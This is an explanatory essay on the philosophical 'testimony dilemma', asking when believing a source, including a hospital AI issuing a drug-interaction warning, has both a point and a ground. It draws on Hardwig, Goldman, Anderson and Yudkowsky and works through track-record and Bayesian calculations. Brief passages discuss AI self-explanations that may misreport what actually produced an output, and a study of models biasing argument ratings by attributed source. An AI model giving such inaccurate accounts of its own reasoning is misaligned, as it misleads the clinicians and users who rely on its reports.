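# The testimony dilemma: whether relying on a source's word can have both a point and a ground

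## The dilemma and the distinctions it depends on

The testimony dilemma is an argument in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. It concludes that believing something on someone else's word never makes complete sense, because either the hearer could have done without the source's word or the hearer has no good basis for accepting it. People get most of what they know about history, science and one another from what others tell them, so the conclusion, if true, would apply to many of their beliefs, including those they now get from AI systems.

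A doctor is about to prescribe an antibiotic to a patient who takes a drug for an irregular heartbeat when the hospital's AI system displays a warning that the two drugs are unsafe together for him. The screen might also give the reasons, which are that both drugs delay the heart's electrical recovery after each beat and that his last blood test showed low potassium, which makes the delay more dangerous. The doctor can check all of that against his chart and her own training. Once she has, she believes the drugs are unsafe because of those reasons, and the warning itself seems to play no part in her belief. If the screen shows only the warning, she has nothing to check, and it is hard to see why she should believe it.

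Stated generally, the argument runs:

1. Either the source gives reasons that the hearer can assess, or it does not.
2. If it does, its word adds nothing.
3. If it does not, the hearer has no ground to believe it.
4. So deference never has both a point and a ground.

Premise 2 is the idle horn of the dilemma, and premise 3 is the unfounded horn. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. "Point" has a narrow sense here. A warning that sends the doctor to look up a potassium level is useful to her even if the warning itself supports nothing once she has looked. But she is then using the system as a reminder, not deferring to it.

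No single text sets out the argument in these four lines. Its parts come from philosophical work on testimony, expertise and moral deference (whether one may take a moral view on someone else's word), and from newer writing about AI. In the AI literature, *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* describes a closely related problem. To use a system's explanations well, decision-makers have to monitor and question them, and that attitude is in tension with trusting the system.

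Testimony is a statement that a source offers to a hearer as true, and that the hearer may believe because the source said it. Deference is believing a claim because a source holds or asserts it, and not because one has judged the case for it. Some philosophers would define testimony more narrowly. C. A. J. Coady's 1992 account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* presents alongside its rivals, requires that the statement be evidence for what it states, that the speaker have the relevant competence or credentials, and that the statement address people who need evidence on an unresolved question. Critics object that a known crank still testifies when he announces that humans burst into flames all the time, although his saying so is not evidence that they do. Elizabeth Fricker accordingly puts no restriction on the subject or on the speaker's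 relation to it. The wide definition suits the dilemma better, since a narrow one would let people escape the argument by denying that a statement counts as testimony. The wide definition can also cover machines. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) counts even a machine's predicted finishing time as a type of testimony, because the user factors it into a decision. Whether software can give its word as a person does is a harder question.

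### What "explain yourself" can ask for

Suppose the doctor types "Explain yourself" under the warning. She may want to know why the drugs are unsafe. The answer would then consist of supporting reasons, meaning considerations that bear on whether the claim is true, such as the heart's delayed recovery and the low potassium.

She may instead want to know why she should listen to this system. She then needs reasons for trust, which bear on whether the source is likely to be right and sincere. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists investigated the system's last 500 warnings and confirmed 480 of them. Its track record (the share of its past claims that somebody checked and found true) is then 96 per cent. That figure is relevant to what she should do, even though it contains no pharmacology.

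The doctor may instead want to know how the system reached its warning. Operative reasons are the considerations or computations that led the source to its claim. They may differ from the supporting reasons, though one hopes that a careful human expert's operative reasons match them. The system might have produced its warning because the patient's record resembled those of other patients on the same ward who did badly, with his potassium playing no part. Everything on the screen about potassium would still be true, but the doctor would be mistaken about the system if she took it to explain how the warning arose.

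Philosophers of action draw a related distinction between normative, motivating and explanatory reasons. *Explanation, Justification, and Responsibility* (HLRS, 2023) is the abstract of a talk at the Stuttgart supercomputing centre HLRS that applied this distinction to AI. Normative reasons correspond roughly to supporting reasons, while the other two both concern what produced an action. Reasons for trust have no obvious place in this scheme, because it covers an agent's reasons for acting but not a bystander's reasons for relying on the agent.

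Lawmakers have used the word "explanation" to ask for different things. Babic and Cohen (2024) discuss Canada's proposed Bill C-27, which would require organisations to explain an automated prediction, on request, to anyone it significantly affects. The explanation would have to include "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". This means giving the operative reasons, and a persuasive case for the prediction would not be enough. A review of their article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes one way people could detect that they had been given a persuasive case instead of the operative reasons. Explanations that software constructs after the fact can differ between decisions, so people who compare theirs may find that they were told different rules.

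The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) encourages developers of some medical software to provide all three kinds of reasons. Its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), includes drug-interaction warnings among its examples. The guidance interprets a statute that exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let the professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that developers meet this condition by identifying the guidelines or studies behind the advice, which are supporting reasons, and by describing the results of validation studies, which are reasons for trust. It adds that a clear view of how the software applied its logic to the particular patient will help the professional, which comes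 closest to operative reasons. The FDA also considers that software for urgent decisions fails the condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. So whether a hearer "can assess" a source's reasons, in the words of premise 1, depends on her circumstances as well as on what the source supplies.

The dilemma is stated only in terms of "reasons", and much of its force comes from failing to distinguish supporting reasons from reasons for trust. If "reasons" means supporting reasons throughout, premise 3 implies that a doctor who knows about the 480 confirmed warnings but cannot follow the pharmacology has no ground for believing the 501st, which seems wrong. If the word also covers reasons for trust, premise 3 becomes much more plausible, since a hearer with neither a case for the claim nor any sign that the source is reliable is in a poor position to believe it.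 But premise 2 then fails, because the doctor can learn nothing about these two drugs from the pharmacists' figure until the system issues its warning. The figure and the warning support the claim only together. Each premise is therefore most plausible on the reading that undermines the other. A defender of the dilemma has to keep to supporting reasons and show that reasons for trust are either unobtainable or not enough.

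### How much the third premise demands

Philosophers of testimony have long argued about what a hearer needs before she may believe a speaker. Reductionism holds that she needs positive reasons to think the source reliable, and that these reasons cannot ultimately rest on testimony. The position goes back at least to David Hume and is motivated mainly by a worry about gullibility. Global reductionists ask for reasons to think that people's reports are reliable in general, while local reductionists ask for reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. Faulkner notes in *Testimony and Trust* that the position can be put in terms of trust, in the thin sense in which a person trusts the ice to hold her weight. A reductionist would want the doctor to have something like the pharmacists' audit, and a strict one would want her to have more than the pharmacists' word for it.

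Non-reductionism, which goes back at least to Thomas Reid, gives the hearer a presumptive right to believe what she is told unless she has a standing reason to think it false or unlikely. This easily explains why a traveller may believe a stranger's directions to her hotel, and why a small child may believe a parent, though neither has much evidence that the speaker is reliable. Opponents object that the view also seems to permit a reader to believe an anonymous blogger merely because she knows nothing against him. Reid based the presumption partly on a natural human disposition to tell the truth, and it is far from obvious that software has such a disposition.

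Premise 3 is more demanding than either position. Even the reductionist, the stricter of the two, requires only reasons for trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens its discussion with a friend, known to be a very reliable sports reporter, who says that your team won last night. It treats your belief as clearly justified, although she hasn't said how she knows. A reductionist can agree, because you have good evidence that she is reliable. Premise 3 implies that your belief is groundless because she did not give you her evidence about the match, so a reductionist can reject that premise.

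One way to close the gap is to argue that a hearer who cannot judge the subject cannot get reasons for trust either. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, reports an argument of this kind from Elijah Millgram and Thi Nguyen. To learn whether an expert has a reliable track record, a layperson has to find out whether the expert's earlier claims were true. That takes some independent access to the truth about them, and a person with such access is in effect already an expert, with "no (or at least, less) need to defer". If the argument works, the dilemma also applies to assessing the source, since only hearers with little use for the source could test it. But the qualification in brackets weakens the argument considerably, because a hearer with less need to defer may still have some, and the dilemma's conclusion is that deference *never* has both a point and a ground.

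Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, argues that clinicians need explanations of AI output, but his argument does not support premise 3. He contrasts two positions on systems whose workings nobody can follow. The Validation View is that a clinician may use such a system's output if the system has passed the tests that medicine applies to drugs and devices. Its proponents point out that doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism decades of research have failed to explain. The Explanation View, which Holm defends, is that she must also have an explanation of why the system produced the output. Holm grants that validation can give a clinician good reason to think the system is right, but he argues that doctor and patient need an explanation to make decisions together. In an example from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system recommends removing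 both of a patient's breasts, and her doctor cannot tell her why that is likely to go better than the alternatives. The patient lacks something she needs in order to choose, even if she and her doctor have excellent grounds for thinking the recommendation correct.

### Which premise each way out denies

Premise 1 is awkward to deny outright because it has the form "either it does or it does not". A better objection is that it overlooks partial cases. Our doctor may be able to judge the source's claim about potassium but not its claim about how the two drugs interact. If the potassium claim turns out to be right, she has some reason to trust the source about the interaction, where she still needs its word. Deference would then have both a modest point and a modest ground.

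Those who deny premise 2 hold that a source's word can still count for a hearer who has reasons of her own, but they disagree about how. Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's word should replace the hearer's own reasons, a view called preemption. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects preemption for AI systems, partly because a doctor who set aside her own medical reasoning for an opaque verdict would get no other reasoning in exchange. He instead treats the output of a demonstrably reliable system as one reason to weigh with the others. On this view, the user defers by default but holds back if the question lies outside the domain in which the system was validated, if there are signs of bias or recurring error, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if she has evidence the system plausibly did not take into account. The last condition would apply if the patient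 had mentioned that morning that he stopped taking the heart drug a week ago. Defenders of premise 2 would answer that the supporting reasons screen off the source's word, meaning that once the hearer has them, the word no longer changes how probable the claim is.

Premise 3 has the most opponents. Reductionists and proponents of the Validation View in medicine reject it because reasons for trust can suffice. Non-reductionists reject it because the hearer may start from a presumption in the source's favour. John Hardwig argued in 1985 that one should believe some things on experts' say-so without having any evidence for them oneself. According to Worsnip, more recent writers reply that a reliable person's say-so is already evidence. Assurance theorists think the ground is of a different kind. In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman (2005) distinguishes influencing the evidence available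 to a hearer from inviting her to trust you, and argues that a speaker who tells someone something invites the hearer's trust and takes on a responsibility by doing so. That would give the hearer a ground even though the speaker has offered no argument. It is much less clear whether an AI system can issue such an invitation than whether it can have a track record.

### Terms for AI systems

Many current AI systems are built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and that produces its answers by repeating such predictions. A chain of thought is the working that a language model writes out before its final answer. A self-explanation is an AI system's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. It is faithful if it correctly reports the operative reasons. Interpretability evidence is what researchers find out about a system's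 computation by examining or altering its internal states, which are the numbers it calculates between input and output.

In the drug case, a self-explanation might read "I flagged this combination because the patient's potassium is low". This includes a supporting reason, the low potassium, which the doctor can check in the chart. It also includes a claim about what led the system to its warning, which she cannot check there. That claim is more testimony from the same source. If she asked for operative reasons because she was unwilling to take the system's word, she is now being asked to take its word again, on a subject she is even less able to judge. Interpretability evidence avoids this circle because it does not depend on what the system says about itself, although the doctor will normally have to take the researchers' word for what they found.

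## Grounds for believing a source whose reasons one cannot assess

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists some things he believes without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because of its carburettor, that his irregular heartbeat is a premature ventricular contraction. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but he could not gather it for all of them, because there is too much and much of it takes years of training to understand. If the dilemma's third premise is true, he has no ground for most of these beliefs, but he argues that he can have one.

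Hardwig supposes that A has evidence for a proposition p, meaning anything that counts towards establishing that p is true, and that B has none. But B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, typically because B has good reasons to think that A has carried out whatever inquiry p requires. Hardwig claims that B therefore has good reasons to believe p. In the simplest cases A need not be an expert, as when a driver believes the service station attendant who has just checked his oil.

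Hardwig then supposes that B has not done the inquiry, lacks the competence to do it and perhaps could never acquire it, cannot judge the merits of A's evidence, and may not even understand how it supports p. Hardwig is in roughly this position on relativity, since he struggled badly with first-year calculus. He thinks B's belief can still be rational. He argues that people in a complex culture collectively know far more that bears on any one person's beliefs than that person could ever learn. If B's belief were irrational, a very large share of what everyone in such a culture believes would be too, and its members would become less rational as the culture found out more.

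Experts also rely on one another's word, so it would not help to say that only they have rational beliefs about their subjects. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places then narrowed 300,000 interesting events down to 47. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. Anyone who accepts premise 3 has to say that these physicists have no ground for believing their own result.

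A sceptic could accept even that, but the dilemma would then be a problem for nearly all science and not especially for advice from experts or machines. A more serious limitation is that the argument is conditional. It covers what B may believe once B has good reasons to think that A has good reasons, but not how B gets them. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, suggests that the conditional part is hardly controversial. If B knows that A knows p, B can infer p, since nobody can know a falsehood. Kappel is more interested in cases where B lacks adequate evidence that A has done the work properly, which he thinks are common in large collaborations. He treats trust as a disposition to believe certain sources without first inferring that they are reliable. If B is disposed to trust good sources and to stop when there are signs of error, this trust can produce knowledge, at least on the view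 that a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process. That may well be right about physicists who already trust the right colleagues, but it is less useful to the doctor with the drug warning, who wants to know whether this system is a good source.

### Whether a source's word is evidence

Hardwig also makes a claim he admits is odd, that B's good reasons for believing p are evidence only that A knows what he is talking about, not evidence for p. He argues that the case for p is no stronger after B learns of A's evidence than it was before. He also argues that a chain of people relying on one another must end with somebody who has the evidence itself, because nobody can establish a truth by investigating what other people believe about it. In a footnote, he considers a case in which one expert, A, has evidence for p, another, C, has evidence against it, and B sides with A. He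 says A's evidence counts against C's, but B's reasons for believing A do not.

Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, replies that B's good reason to believe that A has good reason to believe p is itself evidence for p. Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, takes up Almassi's complaint that Hardwig's position is incoherent. On Hardwig's account, B may believe A because B has reason to think A has evidence for p. But experts constantly rely on other experts, as the physics paper illustrates, and if testimony is never evidence, an expert who learned p from a colleague has no evidence for p. B would therefore be wrong to think that A has evidence in a great many ordinary cases.

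Moretti's own objection uses probability. Let P be a hypothesis about black holes, E the fact that an astrophysicist has asserted P, and K the claim that she has strong evidence for P. Suppose that one thing is evidence for another if learning it raises the other's probability. E raises the probability of K, and K raises the probability of P. E then raises the probability of P as long as it would not make P less likely for someone who already knew whether K was true. This condition is needed because evidential support does not always carry over from one link to the next, but it normally holds when an expert speaks about natural science.

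Suppose a layperson gives K a probability of 0.2. She would give P a probability of 0.95 if K were true and 0.4 if it were false, so her probability for P is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.51. Then she hears the astrophysicist assert P, which raises her probability for K to 0.9. If the assertion bears on P only through K, her probability for P is now 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4, or about 0.90.

Moretti concedes that Hardwig could be talking about the evidence that a whole community has. Hardwig's first argument seems to be that the world has no more evidence about black holes after the layperson hears of the hypothesis than before. But on this reading the claim is much less interesting, because it no longer conflicts with what people ordinarily mean when they call expert testimony evidence.

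This disagreement matters very little for premise 3, because B has a ground on either view, whether or not we call it evidence. It matters more in the theory of knowledge. If knowing something requires having evidence for it, then on Hardwig's view the physicists as a community may know their result although no single physicist does. Alternatively, he suggests, people can know things "vicariously", without the evidence and perhaps without full understanding. His critics need not accept either conclusion. But Hardwig's claim is a useful reminder that if a thousand people believe the astrophysicist, their beliefs are not a thousand new pieces of evidence for P.

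### The regress about identifying experts

None of this helps B find out whether A is any good. Hardwig thinks laypeople can spot only the more obvious quacks, and would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion that their own doctor is incompetent. They can ask other doctors, but then they are relying on those doctors and can ask the same question about them.

Worsnip reports an argument from Elijah Millgram and Thi Nguyen that anyone able to check an expert's track record hardly needs the expert. This leads to a regress, because the dilemma recurs as a problem about assessing the source instead of its claim.

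Nguyen argues in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* that it takes an expert to recognise an expert only on what he calls cognitive islands, domains that have no test an outsider can apply and no link to another domain that has one. He thinks morality and aesthetics are likely examples. Car repair is not an island, because a driver who knows no mechanics can learn something about a mechanic from whether the repaired car starts. Particle physics isn't one either. Outsiders cannot judge it directly, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and outsiders can see whether reactors work. Millgram is more pessimistic. Nguyen reports him as arguing that only members of an academic discipline can apply its standards, and as citing the example of university deans, who have to take a department's word about whom to hire.

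The regress also assumes that anyone who can check a source could do without it, which is false even on an island. Nguyen imagines a friend, Samantha, whose moral judgements almost always match those he reaches after thinking a case through. It takes him a month to reach conclusions that she reaches in moments. When a student plagiarises and he has to decide at once whether to report it, he follows her advice. He has checked many of her judgements and could check this one, but not in time. The hospital's pharmacists may be in a similar position. They could investigate any particular warning if they had a free afternoon, but not every warning before a doctor prescribes.

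Nguyen himself worries about islands for a different reason. People there have to use their own judgement to choose their experts, so someone with bad moral judgement will tend to choose advisers who make it worse. He calls the result a runaway echo chamber, and he thinks it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

### What a novice can go on

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. A general presumption that people should be believed doesn't help, because it applies equally to both. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals by qualified people, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

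A novice who cannot follow an argument may still be able to see how a debate is going. If one expert can answer every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other never has an answer in return, the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because it supports the expert's conclusion through her competence rather than her premises. An expert's arguments can therefore give a hearer reason to trust her even if the hearer cannot assess whether they support the conclusion. This evidence can mislead, since a well-coached witness can look well informed. Goldman thinks that Hardwig gives this possibility too little attention. That seems a little harsh, because Hardwig's formula already requires B, the hearer, to have reasons of this general kind. Hardwig mostly lacks an account of where B could get them.

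Evidence of bias is often easier to find. Goldman cites work by Friedberg and colleagues on published reports about new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. A reader can use that difference without knowing any oncology.

A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with the first expert when she is right than when she is wrong. Suppose that an expert, X, believes 80 per cent of the true hypotheses in her field and 20 per cent of the false ones. She is then four times as likely to believe a hypothesis if it is true as if it is false, so a novice who learns that she believes it should multiply the odds on it by four. If a second expert, Y, is equally good and reaches his view independently, his agreement multiplies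 the odds by four again, making sixteen in all. But if Y believes whatever X believes, he would agree with her whether she was right or wrong, so his agreement multiplies the odds by one, which leaves them unchanged. Goldman shows that this can happen even if Y does not always follow X. If Y agrees with X 80 per cent of the time regardless of whether she is right, the factor is 0.8 divided by 0.8, which is still one. For the same reason, a doctor gains no further evidence by learning that a second hospital, running the same software on the same patient record, got the same warning.

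Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get, and his defence of them is also a reply to the regress. Whether a novice can check a claim can depend on when she considers it. His example is the claim that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. When he wrote, ordinary people could only guess whether it was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If somebody's predictions of this kind keep coming true, she evidently has a method that other people lack, even if they don't know what it is. Similarly, there are tens of thousands of medicines, so a doctor who regularly picks one that works is unlikely to be guessing.

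A novice can have good evidence that an astronomer is reliable and still need the astronomer. In Goldman's cases, she learns the right answers only after the event, and having seen the last ten eclipses does not enable her to predict the next one. This is a reply to the regress objection that anyone who knows the right answers hardly needs the expert. Goldman adds that experts whose records people have verified can train and vouch for others, so a few good track records can support trust in many more people. He does not claim that this always works. A juror, for instance, cannot look up the track records of the expert witnesses in a trial.

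### Credentials and reliability

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic, arguing that anyone with a high school education and access to the web can judge which scientists to trust. She ranks expertise from laypersons, through scientists in other fields, up to active researchers and leaders in the relevant field. She judges honesty by signs such as conflicts of interest and misleading quotation. She also asks whether people respond to their critics. In her example, someone who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils, and a palaeontologist lists a series running from a four-legged hoofed animal to modern whales. The first speaker then repeats the claim, and even a reader who has never heard of these animals can see that this is not an answer.

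Anderson tries out her criteria on climate change, starting from Wikipedia. She quickly finds a survey by Doran and Zimmerman in which 97 per cent of climatologists who actively publish on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to it. She also finds a petition on the other side with 31,072 claimed signatories. When *Scientific American* sampled 30 of those who claimed a doctorate in climate science, it found one active researcher.

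Worsnip objects that these criteria mostly track status, or public recognition as an authority, which is not the same as being reliably right. Someone who thinks that scientific institutions favour researchers who affirm climate change will not be persuaded by the fact that recognised researchers affirm it. More generally, Worsnip sees a difficulty in defining experts, since those with the right public standing are easy to find but not always worth believing, and it is hard to tell who is reliably right.

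The objection is stronger against some of Anderson's criteria than others. A reader can learn something from the exchange about fossils about how one speaker handles evidence, whatever posts the speakers hold. Degrees, citations and prizes are more vulnerable, and their value as evidence depends on whether anyone outside the profession would notice if it failed. Nguyen gives the example of aeronautical engineers. Planes rarely crash, so outsiders have reason to trust the profession's standards and therefore its licences. Without such an outside test, a licence is evidence only of what other members of the profession think.

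Anderson also accepts that people may have good criteria available and not use them. She describes an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people the photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed authors on climate science. When an author called global warming a high risk, 89 per cent of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, but only 23 per cent of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the same authors called the risk low, the figures were 51 and 86 per cent. The experiment shows that many participants were not going by the credentials, which is a serious problem for public debate, but it does not show that they had no ground for trusting the authors.

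### How far a track record reaches

Suppose the hospital's pharmacists check 300 of the AI system's warnings, chosen at random, and find no errors. If the system were wrong 1 per cent of the time, the probability of finding none would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9 per cent, and it would be lower still if the system were wrong more often. The pharmacists can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the limit after *n* clean checks is 3 divided by *n*, so they would need about 3,000 clean checks to lower the limit to one in a thousand. The audit described earlier, in which the pharmacists confirmed 480 of 500 warnings, would put the error rate between about 2.5 and 6 per cent.

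These calculations assume that the checks are independent. If all 300 warnings concerned the same two drugs in very similar patients, they might amount to little more than one check. The calculations also assume that the unchecked warnings resemble the checked ones. The usual way to ensure this is to choose which warnings to check at random, which is very effective when possible. Suppose nine-tenths of the system's warnings concern long-established drugs, where it is never wrong, and the rest concern a new drug, where it is wrong half the time. Its overall error rate is then 5 per cent, and the probability that 300 randomly chosen warnings would include no errors is 0.95³⁰⁰, or about one in five million.

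But suppose the drug is so new that nobody has the data to check warnings about it. The pharmacists can then select only from the warnings about established drugs, and they will find no errors however many they check. Their 1 per cent limit is correct for the established drugs but gives the doctor no information about the new one, and 30,000 clean checks instead of 300 would not change that. Random selection protects against unrepresentative checks only if every claim has some chance of selection, and a claim that nobody can check has none.

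There are also reasons to expect a source to do worse on questions that nobody can check. Often people cannot check an answer because evidence is scarce, which also makes it harder for the source to get it right. A source that improves through correction can have been corrected only where somebody knew better. And an insincere source runs no risk of exposure on such questions.

Extrapolation is still reasonable in some cases. Nobody can yet check the prediction for 2130, but astronomers calculate eclipses centuries ahead by the same method they used for eclipses that people have since observed, and the main difference is the date. An astronomer's success with eclipses would give much less support to her opinion about whether there is life in another galaxy. The best sample for estimating a source's reliability on questions that are now uncheckable would be its past claims that were uncheckable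 at the time but have since been checked. Even that sample would leave out the questions that nobody has become able to check, and those may be the hardest. On a cognitive island, the answers could remain just as hard for an outsider to check, however long she waited.

So premise 3 is false as a general claim, but a weaker version still holds. When nobody has been able to check a source's answers to a kind of question, a good record on other questions is not enough. The hearer also needs some reason to think that whatever made the source reliable on those questions will work on this one. For the new drug, the doctor would need to find out whether the system bases its warnings on something like pharmacology or on patterns in the records of patients who took older drugs. These are the system's operative reasons, and its track record does not reveal them.

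## What a source's word adds once its reasons are given

According to premise 2, the drug warning adds nothing once the doctor has checked the reasons for it. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky uses probability theory to argue for something close to this.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Argument Screens Off Authority" starts with two surprising claims about rocks, both made without reasons. A listener called Arthur thinks the claim from Barry, a famous geologist, is 90 per cent likely to be true, and gives 10 per cent to the claim from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. Arthur then asks both of them for a full technical case, and the two cases turn out equally good. If Arthur can follow the technicalities, Barry now has at best a slight advantage. Equal credentials, however, don't cancel a difference in arguments. If David gives Arthur a convincing argument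 about physics and Ernie gives him a poor one, David's claim keeps its large advantage even after Arthur learns that they have the same credentials. An expert's opinion therefore adds little for someone who fully knows the argument, though the argument is still useful to someone who already knows the expert's opinion.

Yudkowsky explains this with a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. While it is on, the pavement is 90 per cent likely to be slippery. If all you know is that it is night, the probability is a tenth of that, or 9 per cent. But if you know that the sprinkler is on, learning that it is night leaves the probability at 90 per cent, because night makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler. The sprinkler screens off the night. He proposes a similar chain for experts:

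truth → argument → expert belief

True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts tend to believe what good arguments support. As with Moretti's astrophysicist, an expert's belief supports the claim by indicating that there is a good case for it. But for anyone who already knows whether there is a good argument, the expert's belief has nothing more to contribute:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

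The bar means "given", so the claim is as probable given both the argument and the expert's belief as it is given the argument alone. This is premise 2 in mathematical form.

The equation follows from the chain, but Yudkowsky does not think real cases fit the chain perfectly. Good authorities are more likely to know about any counterevidence, and a hearer cannot make up for this by listening to the evidence a speaker did consider. A pharmacologist who agrees with the warning has probably thought about whether the patient's other medicines affect the conclusion, and a student who recites the same argument probably hasn't. Judging how strong a step in an argument is can also take decades of experience. Yudkowsky would give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself, although he adds that he has found a small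 mistake in one of Jaynes's books and that algebra trumps authority. Finally, if the hearer cannot follow the argument, the speaker is only "uttering mystical syllables", and whether the hearer believes them will depend heavily on who the speaker is.

In the comments under the essay, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that people rarely give complete technical arguments to audiences who can understand them, and that the arguments they do give are often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but still thought that people who can partly evaluate an argument usually give authority too much credit and should rely on argument wherever they can. He made an exception for global warming, where there are so many different observations that someone trying to check them all will do even worse than someone trying to pick the right authority. Another reader replied 17 years later that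 much of the public now gives experts too little credit, that popular cranks often debate better than the experts they oppose, and that the cranks' audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical arguments.

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "argument". In Yudkowsky's chain, it means that there is good evidence and reasoning for a claim. But a hearer receives a text or a speech, which may leave something out or contain a mistake that she misses. Reading something that looks like a good argument therefore doesn't screen off the expert's belief, even though the existence of a good argument does.

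### A hearer who can partly check the argument

This example uses invented numbers to show how much difference this makes. Let H be the claim that the two drugs are unsafe together for this patient, and suppose the doctor initially gives H a probability of 0.5. Let A be the claim that there is a sound argument for H, meaning one with accurate evidence that supports H well. Suppose the probability of A is 0.8 if H is true and 0.1 if H is false, since a false claim can occasionally have good evidence behind it.

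A pharmacologist has looked into the question. He endorses H (E) with probability 0.9 if there is a sound argument (A) and 0.2 if there is not. The doctor also reads the argument herself, and it passes her check (C) with probability 0.9 if it is sound and 0.4 if it is not. E and C are independent given A. Once we know whether there is a sound argument, learning the pharmacologist's verdict doesn't change the probability that the argument passes the doctor's check.

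If H is true, the pharmacologist endorses it with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. If H is false, he endorses it with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. Since the doctor began at even odds, his endorsement takes her to 0.76 ÷ (0.76 + 0.27), or about 0.74. The same method gives the other results:

| What the doctor knows | Probability of H |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 |
| The argument passes her check (C) | 0.64 |
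| The pharmacologist endorses H (E) | 0.74 |
| Both C and E | 0.81 |
| There is a sound argument (A), with or without E | 0.89 |

The bottom row illustrates Yudkowsky's equation. If the doctor knew that there was a sound argument, the pharmacologist's endorsement would make no difference to her. But she knows only that the argument passed her check, which puts her probability at 0.64, and his endorsement then raises it to 0.81. Relying on his word therefore has a point, because it moves her a long way even after she has read his reasons. It also has a ground, because he endorses claims much more often when there is a sound argument for them. She needs some evidence that he does, which his track record could supply.

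Her own reading of the argument also matters. If the argument fails her check and the pharmacologist still endorses H, her confidence in H should be about 0.45, lower than where she began.

This also reveals a problem with premise 1, which divides sources into those that give reasons the hearer can assess and those that do not. If assessing an argument means telling for certain whether it is sound, the doctor cannot do it, and neither can most people on most subjects. If it only means being more likely to judge an argument sound when it is sound than when it isn't, she can do it, and premise 2 is false in her case.

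A source's word can matter even to a hearer who already has all the evidence. Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, imagine someone who quickly works out that her share of a restaurant bill is £17.88. The other nine diners are as good at arithmetic as she is, and they all get £17.99. They haven't told her about any item she overlooked, but it would be very strange if she were not now less sure of her answer. Philosophers call this kind of evidence higher-order, because it is about whether a person has responded properly to the evidence she already had.

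### Explanations that pass whether or not they are sound

The doctor gains from reading the argument only because unsound arguments fail her check fairly often. Suppose that someone writes the explanations to be convincing, and that unsound ones now pass with probability 0.9, just as sound ones do. A pass then carries no information. If the pharmacologist endorses H and the argument passes, the doctor should put H at 0.74, the same as if she had not read the argument. People find some explanations persuasive whether or not they are true, and the doctor may not realise that this has happened to her. If she still thinks that unsound arguments pass only 40 per cent of the time, she will put H at 0.81, even though the explanation has given her no more reason to believe it.

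Now suppose the pharmacologist is equally indiscriminate and endorses H with probability 0.9 even if there is no sound argument. The doctor's probability should then return to 0.5, because the expert's verdict and the convincing explanation she read together give her no evidence.

The example also assumes that the doctor's check does not depend on who is speaking. If she reads an argument more leniently because she knows that the pharmacologist accepts it, a pass partly reflects his endorsement, and she will count the same evidence twice. Language models seem prone to a related error. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi 2026) describes a preregistered study in which several AI systems rated the strength of short policy arguments, with each text kept fixed while the name of its supposed source changed. GPT-6 Sol gave an argument about national security a mean rating of 0.359 when it was attributed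 to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.639 when it was attributed to the College Republicans. For an argument about civil rights, the ratings were 0.742 and 0.721. A general preference for one group would have produced a similar gap on both texts.

Loi's explanation is that some models rate an argument lower when it does not fit the views they associate with its source. His evidence includes the models' written comments. In an earlier exploratory audit, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 rated an argument for keeping Germany's limit on public borrowing slightly lower when the supposed author was a leading Social Democrat, and wrote that the position seemed inconsistent with her party's usual stance. Loi acknowledges that the study does not rule out other explanations, and that a model's comments may not reflect how it produced the rating. Two of the systems he tested, including GPT-4o, showed only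 small effects.

Loi accepts that it matters who makes a claim when nobody can check it directly. If a conservative think tank harms its own interests by arguing for a carbon tax, that is some reason to take the argument seriously. But he thinks readers should judge the source separately from the strength of the argument. In the doctor's case, the pharmacologist's reputation is a good reason to give weight to E, but it should not influence C.

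### Whether an authority's word should replace the hearer's reasons

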